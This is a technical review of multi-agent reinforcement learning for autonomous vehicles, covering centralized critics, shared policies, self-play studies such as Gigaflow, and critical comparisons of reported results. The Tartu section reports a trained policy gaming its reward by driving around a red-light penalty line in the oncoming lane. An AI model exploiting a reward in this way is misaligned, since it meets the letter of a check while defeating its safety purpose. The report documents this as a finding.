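If every car maximizes its own score, the sum of the scores is as large as possible, so the cars need no central controller. *The price of decentralization in managing engineering systems through multi-agent reinforcement learning* (2026) explains that QMIX, a later method, can also represent totals that aren't simple sums. It combines the scores with a neural network constrained so that raising one agent's score never lowers the total.

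The two-car junction breaks both rules. Going raises the total from 0 to 4 if the other car yields, but lowers it from 4 to −20 if the other car goes, so no single score for "go" can be right in both cases. If training tries all four pairs of actions equally often, the closest sum of the two cars' scores predicts 7 when both yield, −3 when one goes and −13 when both go. Both cars then always yield and earn 0. The problem is easier if the cars can observe a difference between them, such as which one is closer. Later methods also relax the restriction. Factorization requires a common total to split, so it suits one company's fleet better than cars with separate goals.

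### What a finished policy still assumes

A centralized critic helps the cars learn while the other policies are changing, but the cars no longer have it after training, so it can't help them if they then meet different policies. Each trained actor therefore assumes that other vehicles will behave like those in the final stage of training. If B finished training with an A that went 20 percent of the time, B learned to go. The critic had information about the 10-point penalty for a collision, but B's actor learned only how to respond to that A. If B then meets cars that go 30 percent of the time, it loses an average of 0.9 points per crossing, when yielding would have earned 0.3.

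Lowe and colleagues noticed that agents can overfit to the ones they train with, so they trained several policies for each agent and picked one at random for each episode. Each agent then has to handle a mixture of the others' policies. This makes agents familiar with a wider range of behavior, but only behavior that appears in training. McAlinden and colleagues' results are similarly limited because they assume that teammates in training and testing come from the same distribution.

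Some current driving research claims more for centralized training than the theory supports. *Platooning Connected, Autonomous, and Human-Driven Vehicles* (2026) averages all the vehicles' states before passing them to the critic, which is a practical way to handle a changing number of cars. It also states that centralized training obtains globally optimal policies, but the Climb Game is a counterexample. *Dual-Interaction-Aware Cooperative Control Strategy for Alleviating Mixed Traffic Congestion* (2026) is more cautious. It reports several limitations of plain MAPPO, a common centralized-critic method, in traffic with human drivers, and changes the reward to put more weight on the most difficult interactions.

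*CoopDistill* (Fang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) also adds a check while the cars drive. A conventional planner first finds accelerations for the connected cars along fixed paths. A policy trained with MAPPO then proposes changes to their speed, timing and paths, for example to steer around a blocked car. Before the cars act, the system simulates both plans a short way ahead and uses the learned one only if it is feasible and better for the group. In simulated merges, roundabouts and intersections, this reduced delays by 7 to 27 percent compared with the planner alone, with no collisions.

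The check compares plans for all the connected cars at once, so execution depends on shared information and is no longer fully decentralized. It also has to predict how nearby human drivers will move, and a wrong prediction could cause it to accept a bad plan.

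## What if every vehicle runs the same policy?

If a trained actor suits only the drivers it met in training, one remedy is to put the same actor in every car. This is parameter sharing. All the cars run one set of network weights, the shared policy, and each car feeds it its own observations:

$$a_i \sim \pi_\theta(\,\cdot \mid o_i) \quad \text{for every vehicle } i$$

Here $\theta$ is the policy's weights, and $\sim$ means that the policy draws an action at random from the probabilities it computes. Every car has the same weights but different observations, so one car can brake while another accelerates. Unlike a central controller for a junction, which takes in every car's situation at once, a shared policy handles one car at a time, so the network does not grow with the traffic and each car can still drive itself.

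Engineers usually train a shared policy by self-play, in which it drives among copies of itself. The surrounding traffic improves as the policy does, and engineers don't have to write rules for the other vehicles or record human drivers.

### Pooled experience

*Parameter Sharing Reinforcement Learning Architecture for Multi Agent Driving Behaviors* (Kaushik, Phaniteja and Krishna, 2018) describes an early use of a shared policy in driving. Six cars in a racing simulator learned to keep to their lane. They shared one actor, one critic and one memory of past driving, but each car acted on 65 readings of its own, including its speed and distance from the track edge and nearby cars.

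The shared networks learned the task in 300 episodes. Six separate learners using the same algorithm took 3,000, and only the three cars in front learned to drive. The three behind kept running into them, lost points and learned not to move. A shared policy is less likely to fail this way, because the front cars' experience also improves the weights that the rear cars use.

A single car training alone needed 2,000 episodes. Six cars driving 300 episodes each in parallel produce 1,800 episodes of experience, so the shared networks needed about as much driving as the lone car.

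*Building reliable sim driving agents by scaling self-play* (Cornelisse, Pandya and colleagues, 2025) applied the method to street scenes recorded by Waymo's vehicles. One small network drove up to 64 cars per scene. Each car saw only what was within 50 meters, chose its actions independently and earned its own reward for reaching its destination. After a day of training on one graphics processor (GPU), the cars reached 99.8 percent of their destinations in 10,000 new scenes. On average, 0.44 percent of the cars in a scene collided and 0.31 percent left the road.

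Cornelisse and colleagues point out that most successes of self-play came in variants of zero-sum games, and that driving probably isn't one. In a two-player zero-sum game, an equilibrium strategy guarantees at least a certain result against any opponent. A driving policy has no such guarantee when it meets a car it didn't train with. At a junction, a car that has learned to go because its training partner yields will crash into another car that has also learned to go.

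### What a car knows about its copies

Palanisamy argues that a shared policy reduces non-stationarity, because each vehicle has perfect knowledge of the other vehicles' policies. This is true in one respect, because the learner holds the weights that every car runs. It can therefore change the other cars' policies, run them and use them for prediction.

The copies still change during training, and they all change at once. If a shared policy's chance of going rises from 20 to 30 percent, it rises for both cars immediately, whereas with separate learners the other car would stay the same until its own learner reacted. The traffic therefore changes exactly as fast as the policy does, and old experience goes out of date. Cornelisse and colleagues used PPO, which learns from recent driving and then discards it, a practical approach in a fast simulator.

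After training this source of change disappears, but it does so for cars with different policies too.

Predicting a vehicle's next action also requires knowing its input, even when its policy is known. Suppose the shared policy yields whenever it detects another car and goes otherwise, and a parked truck hides A from B one time in five. A has a copy of B's policy, but if A cannot tell what B sees, it can only predict a 20 percent chance that B will go. A separate learner could have reached the same figure by counting how often B went.

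Connected cars could narrow this gap by sending one another their observations and destinations. They would need to send destinations because the same policy turns left or goes straight depending on where the car is going. Each car would then need time to run the policy on the other cars' observations and destinations before it acted. With an ordinary shared policy, each car does none of this and responds only to its own input.

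### Two copies at the junction

Palanisamy also observes that when all vehicles follow one policy, their objectives become identical. This holds at the two-car junction, where the cars have the same reward rules and arrive in the same situation. This might seem to imply that improving one car's result improves the group's.

Suppose both copies receive the same observation and go with probability $p$. Each then earns

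$$J(p) = 4p - 14p^2$$

on average. The best value is $p = 1/7$, where each car earns about 0.29. This is the collective balance, the one that cars reach when each counts the total reward.

Ordinary training with individual rewards settles somewhere else. Each copy's update measures how that car's reward would change if only that car went more often. But changing the shared weights changes both cars, so the full slope has two parts:

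$$\frac{dJ}{dp} = \underbrace{(3 - 14p)}_{\text{this car goes more often}} + \underbrace{(1 - 14p)}_{\text{the other copy goes more often}} = 4 - 28p$$

The update contains only the first part, which reaches zero at $p = 3/14$, the individual balance, where each car earns about 0.21. The missing part is −2 at that point, so both cars would earn more if both went less often, but the training signal contains no information about this. By symmetry, the missing part equals the effect each car has on the other's reward, so training each copy on the total reward restores it and leads to $p = 1/7$.

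Separate learners moved away from the individual balance because any small gap between their probabilities grew. Two copies of the same policy with the same observation have equal probabilities, so there is no such gap. With the same step size as before, their distance from 3/14 shrinks by 14 percent at each step, which makes the balance stable for copies.

| Cars at the junction | What they learn | Average reward per car |
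|---|---|---|
| Two copies, same observation, own rewards | Each goes with probability 3/14 | 0.21 |
| Two copies, same observation, total reward | Each goes with probability 1/7 | 0.29 |
| Two separate learners, own rewards | One always goes, the other yields | 2 |
| Two copies that can tell themselves apart | One always goes, the other yields | 2 |

No training method can raise the reward in the second row above 0.29, because copies of a policy that receive the same input and choose independently cannot reliably take different roles. If the policy has no randomness, both cars go and crash, or both wait.

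### Telling the copies apart

The remedy is to include an observation that differs between the cars, such as "I am on the right". The policy can then learn one probability of going for the car on the right and another for the car on the left. These behave like the probabilities of two separate learners, so the car on one side ends up always going. If each car is on that side half the time, it earns 3 in half of its crossings and 1 in the rest, an average of 2.

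Training may still settle on left or right by chance, but every copy of the policy then follows the same convention. Any two cars with the same weights can therefore cross safely the first time they meet. This is not guaranteed for cars trained separately.

Each car's observation has to distinguish it from the other cars present. If four cars meet at a four-way junction, each has another car on its right, so all four have the same view. They could use another difference, such as who arrived first. Connected cars could also each broadcast a random number, with the highest going first. A single public coin toss would not be enough, because the cars would still need to agree on which of them "heads" refers to.

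Engineers can also assign roles in advance. Kaushik and colleagues added one input to their network, set to 1 for some cars and 0 for others. Every car earned a reward for lane-keeping, and cars marked 1 earned an extra reward for moving up in the race. The network learned both behaviors with a single set of weights. This method suits lasting differences, like the one between a bus and a taxi, better than deciding who goes first at a junction.

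### Gigaflow

In *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play* (Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues, 2025), researchers at Apple used self-play on a far larger scale, with no recordings of human drivers. Their simulator, Gigaflow, runs 38,400 small worlds in parallel, each with up to 150 road users. One training run covered 1.6 billion km, or about 9,500 years of driving, in under ten days on one machine with eight GPUs. The researchers estimate that the computing costs less than $5 per million km, or under $8,000 for the run.

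A single network controls every road user and learns from each one's individual reward. The reward has terms for reaching a destination, avoiding collisions, staying on the road, stopping at red lights and driving smoothly. To produce varied drivers, the simulator gives each road user its own random weights on most of these terms and feeds the weights to the network as inputs. For example, the base penalty for a collision ranges from 0 to 3, so the network learns driving styles that range from strongly avoiding collisions to largely ignoring the risk of them. The simulator also varies size and acceleration limits, so the same network can move like a pedestrian or a large vehicle. After training, engineers choose a driving style by setting the inputs.

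Each road user observes the position, size and speed of up to 20 others nearby, but not their destinations or reward weights. A car approaching a junction cannot tell whether the other driver is cautious or likely to run the light. By design, the cars lack much of the information that Palanisamy's perfect knowledge would require, even though they all run the same weights. This uncertainty trains the policy to cope with drivers it cannot predict. For the same purpose, the simulator causes up to 5 percent of road users to be occasionally blind to other vehicles and up to 10 percent to brake suddenly for no reason.

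Most driving is uneventful, and a learner gains little from it. The training algorithm therefore skipped the roughly 80 percent of moments whose outcome nearly matched the critic's estimate, which more than doubled the training speed.

Cars running copies of the same policy took a long time to learn to coordinate. In one test, an obstruction forced several highway lanes to merge into one. After 100 million training steps (one step per road user at each moment), the cars left their lanes and crashed. After 10 billion, cars in the leftmost lane sometimes merged. After 100 billion, every car got through. The cars could take different roles based on their different positions, but the policy still had to learn how.

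Cusumano-Towner and colleagues tested one trained policy on several benchmarks without adjusting its weights for any of them. All scores are out of 100.

| Benchmark | Gigaflow | Best earlier method compared |
|---|---|---|
| CARLA, Leaderboard routes | 93 | 90 |
| CARLA, LAV routes | 99 | 94 |
| CARLA, Longest6 routes | 92 | 83 |
| nuPlan, with reactive traffic | 93.8 | 92.2 |
| Waymax | 99.2 | at most 94.3 |

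The results are impressive for a policy that never saw a human drive, with some qualifications. The training maps were distorted versions of CARLA's own, so the CARLA routes were not entirely unfamiliar. The researchers devised the combined Waymax score themselves. In nuPlan and Waymax, simple driver models controlled the speed of the surrounding cars, although the researchers describe the policy as driving among human drivers. The nuPlan cars started from recorded positions and then followed the center of the lane, while the Waymax cars followed the paths that human drivers had taken.

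The best-known result comes from a separate test in Gigaflow's own simulator, where the policy averaged 17.5 years of continuous driving, or more than 3 million km, between incidents. All 50 cars in each world were copies of the policy, set to drive cautiously, with the highest collision penalty from training. The researchers removed the random disturbances to the cars' motion, restored normal traffic lights and let the cars make decisions 15 times per second rather than about three. They also made each car perceive vehicles as slightly larger than they were, which added a safety margin.

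For comparison, the researchers cite one police-reported crash per 829,000 km for human drivers in the United States. Gigaflow's count is stricter in one way, because it includes every collision and every departure from the road. But the human figure comes from mixed traffic with bad weather, distracted drivers and pedestrians, whereas Gigaflow's cars met only careful copies of themselves. The 17.5-year figure shows that these copies drive extremely well with one another, which is what self-play trains most directly.

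### A smaller attempt in Tartu

In *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026) followed Gigaflow's approach, aiming to eventually drive a real car in Tartu, Estonia. They trained two kinds of network on a detailed map of the city, with 32 cars at a time in a small area. Their policies scored between 17 and 30 on the three CARLA benchmarks, where Gigaflow had scored between 92 and 99.

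This was a smaller repetition, with networks about a tenth the size of Gigaflow's. One trained on 57 years of driving and the other on 630, compared with 9,500 for Gigaflow. The Tartu cars also had not trained on CARLA's maps. The network that drove better, a transformer, had about as few collisions with vehicles and pedestrians as Gigaflow. It lost most of its points by breaking traffic rules and failing to complete routes.

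Some of the rule-breaking came from the reward. The simulator marked a red light as a line across the lane entering the junction, and penalized cars for crossing it. The policy learned to drive around the line in the oncoming lane. This accounted for about 16 percent of the 110 red-light violations the researchers watched. Most of the others occurred because CARLA and the training simulator define running a red light differently.

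Another failure is more directly related to self-play. The policy sometimes pulled out to pass a vehicle while another was approaching. Both cars braked in time, but then neither moved, and the route ended. Sisask and colleagues list overreliance on other vehicles' cooperation as one likely cause of the low scores. A policy trained only with copies of itself can depend on the other driver to help resolve a standoff, but CARLA's scripted cars had never learned to do so.

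In another test, copies of the policy drove both cars in 63 encounters between a car on a main road and a car on a side road, with a line marking where the side-road car must give way. None of the cars collided, so a test that counts only collisions between copies would give this policy a perfect score. But the main-road car yielded in 59 percent of the encounters, and hiding the line from the policy changed only one of the 63 outcomes. The copies had a working convention for who goes first, but it had almost nothing to do with the traffic rules.

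The Tartu experiment did confirm that different reward inputs produce different driving behavior. Cars with a collision penalty in the lowest tenth of the range were involved in 49 percent of the collisions, although only about 19 percent of random pairs would include such a car. If one driver in a pair had a low penalty, a high penalty for the other made little difference. The researchers suggest that one driver can do only so much to avoid a collision without the other's cooperation.

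### Is self-play better than training one car?

In *DriveZero* (2026), a team at the carmaker Xiaomi compared training with and without self-play. In the standard version, one car learned in scenes from the nuPlan driving dataset, while the surrounding vehicles either replayed their recorded movements or followed simple scripted rules. In the self-play version, the learning policy also drove up to ten of the other vehicles.

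The single-car version averaged 93.01 across six nuPlan tests. Four self-play versions averaged 92.24, 92.29, 92.40 and 93.11. Only the best self-play version matched single-car training, and its 0.1-point lead is too small to mean much. The comparison was also uneven, because the self-play versions had a quarter as many parallel worlds, twice as many training updates and slightly fewer recorded scenes.

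The single-car policy scored 94.3 on the one nuPlan test that both projects report, slightly above Gigaflow's 93.8. However, the single-car policy had trained on more than 900,000 nuPlan scenes, while Gigaflow had trained on none. Self-play may therefore be more valuable where good recordings are scarce.

Xiaomi's team attributes the small benefit to the benchmark, where scripted cars follow their lanes and do not negotiate as real drivers do. This is plausible, since skill at negotiating would do little to improve a score on such a test. But the team reports no comparison in more responsive traffic, so the explanation remains untested. The team still chose self-play for its own road vehicles, reasoning that learned traffic interacts more naturally.

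Different types of road user can also share too much. *SHRED* (Chang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) trained cars, cyclists and pedestrians together and measured how closely their movements resembled recorded traffic, on a scale from 0 to 1. They scored 0.604 when all three types shared the same network, physics and reward rules, and 0.631 when each type had its own physics, rewards and final network layers. Gigaflow scored 0.619. *SHRED* changed the physics, rewards and network layers together, so the gain may come more from letting pedestrians move like pedestrians than from splitting the network.

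### One policy for a whole fleet

Palanisamy sees the practical use of a shared policy in an operator's fleet in a controlled environment, where one company can give every vehicle the same software. A robotaxi company or a port with automated trucks could do this without its competitors' cooperation. It would train and test one policy, and improvements learned from one vehicle's mistakes would reach all the others in the next update. The vehicles would also share conventions, so any two could handle meeting at a junction without having trained as a pair.

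This uniformity also means that the cars can all make the same mistake at once. Suppose each of 100 cars has a 1 percent chance of stalling in the road on any day. If the failures are independent, one car stalls per day on average, and the chance that ten or more stall on the same day is below one in ten million. If the cause is instead a flaw in the shared policy, and some unusual condition triggers it in every car on one day in a hundred, the average is still one car per day, but all 100 stall together and may block a large part of the city.

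Shared flaws also weaken the protection that drivers give one another. If two drivers each overlook a certain hazard once in a thousand encounters, and their errors are independent, both overlook it once in a million. If both cars run copies of the same policy, and the same lighting or road layout makes both copies overlook the hazard, the rate could be as high as once in a thousand. The rate for real cars would be somewhere in between, because the two copies see the hazard from different places.

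Giving the copies different driving styles does not remove their shared flaws. A cautious copy and a hurried copy may keep different distances from other cars, but they run the same weights, so if one fails to understand a road sign, the other may too. An operator could run several separately trained policies so that a single flaw would stop only part of the fleet. But those policies might have learned different conventions about who goes first, and the cars would lose the main advantage of being copies.

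## Which design does better in direct comparisons?

One way to compare the designs is to test two or more of them in the same driving scenario. Few researchers have set out to do this. Most propose a new method and compare it with older ones, and the new method usually differs from them in several ways at once.

### What a fair comparison needs

A comparison shows the effect of the design only if the other conditions match. The cars should have the same reward, since the reward can affect the results more than the learner does. They should also receive the same information while driving, train for the same length of time, and use settings tuned with equal care.

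A fair comparison should also use the same underlying algorithm for both designs. In *OPTIMA*, Du, Zhao and colleagues (2024) trained 40 simulated cars at a junction for 24 hours with each of three standard algorithms. About 3 of the 40 cars reached their destinations with DDPG, about 10 with SAC, and all 40 with PPO. MADDPG is the multi-agent version of DDPG, and MAPPO is that of PPO, so if a PPO-based method beats MADDPG, the reason may have little to do with what is centralized.

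Researchers should also repeat the training, because its results depend on chance. Suppose one method learns to drive well in 70 percent of training runs and another in 50 percent. With one run each, the better method comes out ahead only 35 percent of the time and behind 15 percent of the time, and the two look the same in the remaining 50 percent. Testing the trained cars in thousands of episodes does not fix this, because every episode tests the same two networks.

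Finally, a comparison should count both collisions and arrivals, since a car that never moves rarely hits anything.

### A coordinator that keeps working on the road

*Compact Latent Coordination for Autonomous Vehicles at Unsignalized Intersections* (Lifshits, Bilik and Katz, 2026) simulates five cars approaching a junction without traffic lights. Three of the cars learned, and the other two drove straight through at 20 m/s whatever happened. Each learning car raised or lowered its target speed by 5 m/s once per second.

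In the new method, a central coordinator receives the position and speed of every car and broadcasts the same four numbers to every learning car. Each learning car combines them with its own position and speed to choose an action. The four numbers are its only information about the other cars. Training gives the numbers their meaning. All the cars share one policy.

Lifshits and colleagues compared this method with two that use central information only in training. VN-MADDPG is a version of MADDPG that explores differently, and QMIXwD is a version of QMIX that also learns from demonstrations. Each method trained for 900 episodes and then drove 100 test episodes, drawn from the same 72 traffic situations.

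| Method | Collisions in training | Collisions in testing | Average steps to cross |
|---|---|---|---|
| Central coordinator | 21 | 0 | 7.8 |
| VN-MADDPG | 132 | 35 | 12.7 |
| QMIXwD | 147 | 31 | 13.2 |

The gap is large, but the coordinator had several other advantages. It kept sending information as the cars drove, so the paper is generous in calling the method decentralized in execution. It also trained in stages, first with one learning car and then with three. When Lifshits and colleagues trained it in a single stage, it succeeded in only 80 percent of episodes, compared with 65 and 69 percent for the two baselines. The staged training may account for much of the lead.

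The reward mattered about as much. The coordinator's reward was the score of the worst-performing car. Replacing this with the average score also reduced success in testing to 80 percent.

The baselines were probably weak as well. They used settings from their original papers and were trained for only 900 episodes, whereas Nakka and colleagues trained MADDPG for 15,000 on a simpler merge. The baselines' success rates were still fluctuating when training stopped.

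One of the paper's own checks, which replaced the coordinator's four numbers with random ones, adds to this suspicion. The average reward fell from 56.6 to 25.7, a small drop compared with the 300-point penalty for a single collision. A drop of that size allows for a collision in only about one episode in ten. Cars that could not see one another and received meaningless messages therefore seem to have crashed less often than either baseline. When the numbers were all zero, the average reward was −304.7, perhaps because the cars had rarely encountered that input in training.

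All the methods used one fixed random seed, so the paper's statistical test (p < 0.001) applies to these particular networks rather than to the methods in general. The winning network had zero collisions in 100 episodes, which is consistent with a true collision rate of up to about 3 percent. The results support using a coordinator that stays active on the road, but the study did not include independent learners.

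Yu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning-based Cooperative Autonomous Driving in Smart Intersections*, ran a much longer test, of 10,000 episodes. A roadside computer steered one, two or three cars through a junction in the CARLA simulator, with five vehicles in total and up to three pedestrians. It used separate policies for turning left, turning right and going straight. Each policy trained first on recordings of real traffic, then in the simulator with MAPPO.

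| Controller | Cars it controlled | Failure rate | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roadside computer | 1 | 0.01% | 5.52 s |
| Roadside computer | 2 | 0.03% | 5.49 s |
| Roadside computer | 3 | 0.02% | 5.25 s |
| Autoware | 1 | 5.31% | 5.77 s |

These percentages correspond to one, three and two failures, so they show no trend. Each added controlled car also replaced one of the simulator's own cars, so the traffic changed along with the number of cars to coordinate. The only outside baseline, Autoware, is general-purpose driving software that had not been trained at this junction. The result shows that a roadside controller can work very well with up to three cars, but Yu and colleagues did not test whether three cars with their own learners would have done worse.

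The experiment by Du and colleagues more cleanly isolates the effect of sharing information on the road. In both designs, 40 cars learned with PPO from the same reward, using central information in training. Each car then drove on its own observations in one design, while in the other the cars' networks also pooled their internal signals as they drove. Crashed cars stayed on the road as obstacles, which makes the task harder than in simulators that remove them.

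The researchers trained each version for up to 24 hours and tested its best network 100 times. They also tried adding safety terms to the reward without any pooling. These terms penalized a car for following within 5 meters and gave the car at fault the whole penalty for a collision.

| Average per test | No pooling | Pooling while driving | No pooling, safety terms in the reward |
|---|---|---|---|
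| Cars that arrived | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| Collisions | 31.4 | 28.4 | 12.6 |
| Departures from the road | 14.4 | 10.3 | 13.5 |
| Average speed | 4.11 | 3.64 | 3.97 |
| Steps until the last car arrived | 479 | 535 | 492 |

Pooling reduced collisions by 10 percent and departures from the road by 28 percent, but also made the cars 11 percent slower. Some of the safety gain may come from the lower speed. The safety terms cut collisions by 60 percent and slowed the cars by only 3 percent.

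Du and colleagues suggest that pooling may have helped more cars use the middle of the junction at once, since the average number there rose from 5.7 to 6.3. But cars also moved more slowly in the middle, so the average may have risen because they took longer to leave. The perfect arrival rate means only that all 40 cars eventually got through, and each test still had about 30 collisions.

### Human drivers as agents or as surroundings

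A design also has to settle which vehicles count as agents in training. Su (2025), in *Facilitating Emergency Vehicle Passage in Congested Urban Areas*, a dissertation, tested this on a simulated 1,500-meter road where automated cars had to clear a path for an emergency vehicle. Three learned methods were compared with ordinary traffic:

- A single automated car learns to create a gap, and the emergency vehicle changes lane once to use it.
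- All the automated cars learn together with MAPPO, and human-driven cars are part of their surroundings.
- All the automated cars learn together with MAPPO, and human-driven cars are agents too.

In the last method, the human-driven cars still follow a fixed policy, although Su sometimes describes them as learning agents. Counting them as agents probably helps by giving the critic their observations and actions. The table shows the emergency vehicle's average travel time on a two-lane road over 20 test runs per condition.

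| Method | Half the cars automated | All cars automated |
|---|---|---|
| No control | 191.2 s | 191.2 s |
| One car makes a gap | 171.5 s | 145.6 s |
| Human-driven cars as surroundings | 162.3 s | 143.0 s |
| Human-driven cars as agents | 150.9 s | 133.8 s |

With half the cars automated, counting human-driven cars as agents saved 11.4 seconds. Su concludes that including them in the learning process is crucial. This is less certain given the last column, where the same method is still 9.2 seconds faster even though every car is automated and there are no human drivers to count. If the cars had trained afresh for that condition, the two MAPPO versions would have been identical, and the gap would be due to chance. If they had trained in mixed traffic, that training could still explain the gap. On wider roads, the gap was about 6 seconds with half the cars automated and 2 seconds with all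 of them, which fits the conclusion better.

The baseline time, measured without control, also differed between two sets of tests. One condition in a separate set, which varied traffic density, repeated the two-lane road with half the cars automated. The learned methods' times changed by less than 3 seconds, but the time without control fell from 191.2 to 171.2 seconds. The best method saved 40 seconds in one set of tests and 21 in the other, and the single car's advantage over no control shrank from 20 seconds to about 1. The methods ranked in the same order both times, so the ranking is more trustworthy than the size of the savings.

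The coordinated methods also needed more training. The method that treated human-driven cars as agents converged after about 7,500 episodes, compared with about 3,000 for the single learning car.

### Central information only in training

An older study, *SMARTS* (Zhou, Luo and colleagues, 2020), comes closer to a fair test of independent learning. It introduced a driving simulator and used it to compare seven algorithms with the same observations, actions and rewards. The cars drove on a two-way road, at a junction without lights, and through a double merge like the one Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues studied. For six of the algorithms, the table shows the percentage of trips that cars completed among simulated background traffic.

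| Algorithm | Design | Two-way road | Double merge | Junction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | Independent learners | 75 | 98 | 45 |
| DQN | Independent learners | 60 | 23 | 5 |
| MADDPG | Central information in training | 87 | 80 | 70 |
| MAAC | Central information in training | 75 | 60 | 68 |
| MF-AC | Central information in training | 50 | 30 | 37 |
| CommNet | Fully centralized, with communication | 65 | 50 | 45 |

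MADDPG did best at the junction, which Zhou and colleagues consider the hardest of the three tasks. They think extra information about the other cars reduced its uncertainty during learning. At the double merge, however, independent PPO beat every centralized method. The choice of algorithm mattered more than the choice of design. PPO and DQN (Q-learning with a neural network) both learned independently, but PPO completed 98 percent of its double merges and DQN only 23 percent.

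The numbers are rough because each comes from only ten test episodes, and some are hard to explain except as noise. Independent PPO completed 45 percent of its junction trips with background traffic but only 7 percent without it, when most of its cars neither crashed nor arrived. CommNet's completion rate for the double merge without traffic is 25 percent in one of the paper's tables and 45 percent in another.

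Liang and colleagues compared five methods on their task of changing lanes around a slow vehicle, first in simulation and then with small robotic vehicles on a two-lane track. They trained the policies only in simulation and tested each method on the track 20 times.

| Method | Collision rate | Successful lane changes |
|---|---|---|
| Independent Q-learning | 100% | 0% |
| MADDPG | 95% | 50% |
| COMA | 35% | 65% |
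| MAAC | 25% | 65% |
| The researchers' own method | 20% | 80% |

Independent Q-learning was one of the worst drivers, but it had one of the lowest collision rates in simulation because it drove slowly and almost never changed lanes. It had not learned the task at all, and on the track it collided every time. Simulated collision rates alone would therefore have been a misleading measure of how well it drove.

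The winning method also trained each vehicle separately, so the results do not show that separate learning fails. However, its vehicles had the advantages of learning basic driving skills beforehand and predicting their neighbors' maneuvers. They collided in 20 percent of runs, compared with 25 percent for MAAC, a difference of one run out of 20. MADDPG, the best method at the SMARTS junction, did almost as badly here as independent Q-learning.

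Irshayyid compared centralized and decentralized training on a larger task, a stream of simulated cars on a highway where one lane ends. Each car in the closing lane could see about 8 meters ahead and behind, and repeatedly chose whether to merge or stay. The centralized critic received information about all the cars, while the decentralized critic received only what one car observed.

Both the centralized and decentralized versions learned to merge. Irshayyid tried three rewards, each combining speed with one other goal: safety, a smooth ride or low fuel use. The decentralized version earned less on all three, and its progress was less steady. But the dissertation shows this only as learning curves and does not report how many cars per hour got through under decentralized training, so the effect on traffic flow is unknown.

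In the decentralized version, all the cars shared one actor, one critic and one memory of past driving, so the experiment mainly compares two kinds of critic for a shared policy. Cars that each learned only from their own experience might have done worse. The centralized version also had an extra network to reduce noise and a mechanism for handling different numbers of cars, either of which could explain part of its lead.

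The centralized version was tested more carefully against MAPPO, which also has a centralized critic. Across eight training runs per reward function, its reward was 2 to 11 percent higher than MAPPO's, so two methods that share a design can still differ noticeably.

The reward again had a large effect. With a speed limit of 20 m/s, the centralized method moved 2,135 cars per hour when the reward was based on the speed of all traffic, and 1,596 when each car's reward combined local speed with a smooth ride. A simple rule that made the lanes take turns moved 1,333. The dissertation's central controller for platoons had a different task, so its results can't be ranked with these.

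### How far from the best possible driving?

These experiments all rank methods against one another, but none measures how far the top-ranked method fell short of the best joint policy, which is the goal that defines a central learner. *Policy Optimality Measurement for Multi-Vehicle Decision-Making* (Han, Zhang and Meng, 2026) proposes a way to measure that gap.

Their reference is Monte Carlo tree search, which tries out sequences of joint actions in simulation and spends more effort on the promising ones. It estimates a score $Q(s, a)$ for each joint action $a$ in situation $s$. Han and colleagues turn these scores into probabilities,

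$$\pi_{\text{ref}}(a \mid s) = \frac{e^{Q(s,a)/\kappa}}{\sum_{a'} e^{Q(s,a')/\kappa}}$$

where a smaller $\kappa$ puts more of the probability on the best actions. They then compare these with the probabilities from the learned policy, $\pi_\theta$:

$$M = \exp\left(-\sum_a \pi_{\text{ref}}(a \mid s)\, \ln \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a \mid s)}{\pi_\theta(a \mid s)}\right)$$

The result is 1 if the two match exactly, and it approaches 0 if the policy almost never takes an action that scores highly in the search. This is meant to detect policies that leave out an essential maneuver. The researchers also score lane changes and speed changes separately, averaging each score over the cars.

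In simulated traffic on a four-lane road, a standard network of fully connected layers scored 0.66 for lane changes and 0.77 for speed, while a more elaborate network scored 0.76 and 0.84. The researchers' own training method scored highest, at 0.97 and 0.99. All the methods used central information in training, so the results do not compare centralized with independent learning.

The two-car junction exposes a problem with the measure. Going and yielding in either order is worth 4 in total, so the reference gives each order nearly half the probability. Suppose that A learns to go 99 percent of the time and B 1 percent. Compare them with two cars that each go half the time, with no coordination. Taking $\kappa = 1$ gives:

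| Joint policy | Average total reward | Score for the joint policy | Score averaged over the cars |
|---|---|---|---|
| A nearly always goes, B nearly always yields | 3.72 | 0.02 | 0.20 |
| Each car goes half the time | −3 | 0.52 | 1.00 |

The cars that crash in a quarter of their crossings score far better than the pair that has almost solved the problem, because a policy loses points for settling on one of two equally good solutions. Averaging over the cars makes this worse, because it measures only whether each car goes about as often as it should, not whether the cars go at different times.

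For methods like QMIX, Han and colleagues can instead build the joint probabilities from the network that combines the cars' scores in training. But the penalty for settling on one solution remains, because QMIX's total never falls when one car's score rises. Once A prefers to go and B to yield, the opposite order must score lowest, or tie for lowest, of all the combinations, including a collision. The cars also do not have this network when they drive. The score averaged over the cars still ignores how their actions fit together. This may be why even the best method, with its scores of 0.97 and 0.99, chose the search's preferred joint action in only 16 percent of cases, compared with 7 percent for a standard method.

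The reference is also approximate. The search is guaranteed to find the optimum only with unlimited time, and here it had 1,200 trials per situation. With three lane choices and three speed choices per car, four cars have 6,561 joint actions, so the search concentrates on those that past experience favors and could miss an unusual but better plan. It also uses the full traffic situation, which a car driving on its own observations does not have.

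A simpler measure is the total reward that the search achieves minus the total that the learned policy achieves from the same starting positions. This would avoid the worst of these problems. The difference is 0.28 for the pair in which A nearly always goes and 7 for the uncoordinated pair.

### What the comparisons support

The results vary with the number of cars and with how much each car's best action depends on what the others are doing at that moment.

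| | Cars mostly keep out of one another's way | Cars must fit around one another |
|---|---|---|
| **A few learning cars** | Designs perform similarly, given a good algorithm | Central information in training often helps, and a live coordinator may help more |
| **Dozens of learning cars** | Little direct evidence | Central information in training seems to help, and pooling on the road adds some safety but costs speed |

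The top row is based mainly on the SMARTS experiments. On the two-way road without background traffic, independent PPO and MADDPG both completed every trip. At the junction with traffic, MADDPG led independent PPO by 25 percentage points. The coordinator's perfect record against two centralized-training methods also suggests that centralization helps, but the coordinator had other advantages, so the size of the benefit is uncertain.

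For larger groups, results from the 40-car junction and the highway merge suggest that centralization brings modest gains and that a well-chosen reward can bring larger ones. In the route-choice experiment with 22 drivers, described earlier, changing the reward also had a larger effect than changing the learner.

The double merge is the clearest exception. Independent PPO completed more trips there than MADDPG, even though central information should help cars weave through one another. This could be chance, since there were only ten test episodes, or PPO may suit the task. In theory, either method could do better, because a centralized critic also adds noise to the updates. The small-vehicle track is another exception, because separately trained vehicles finished both first and last.

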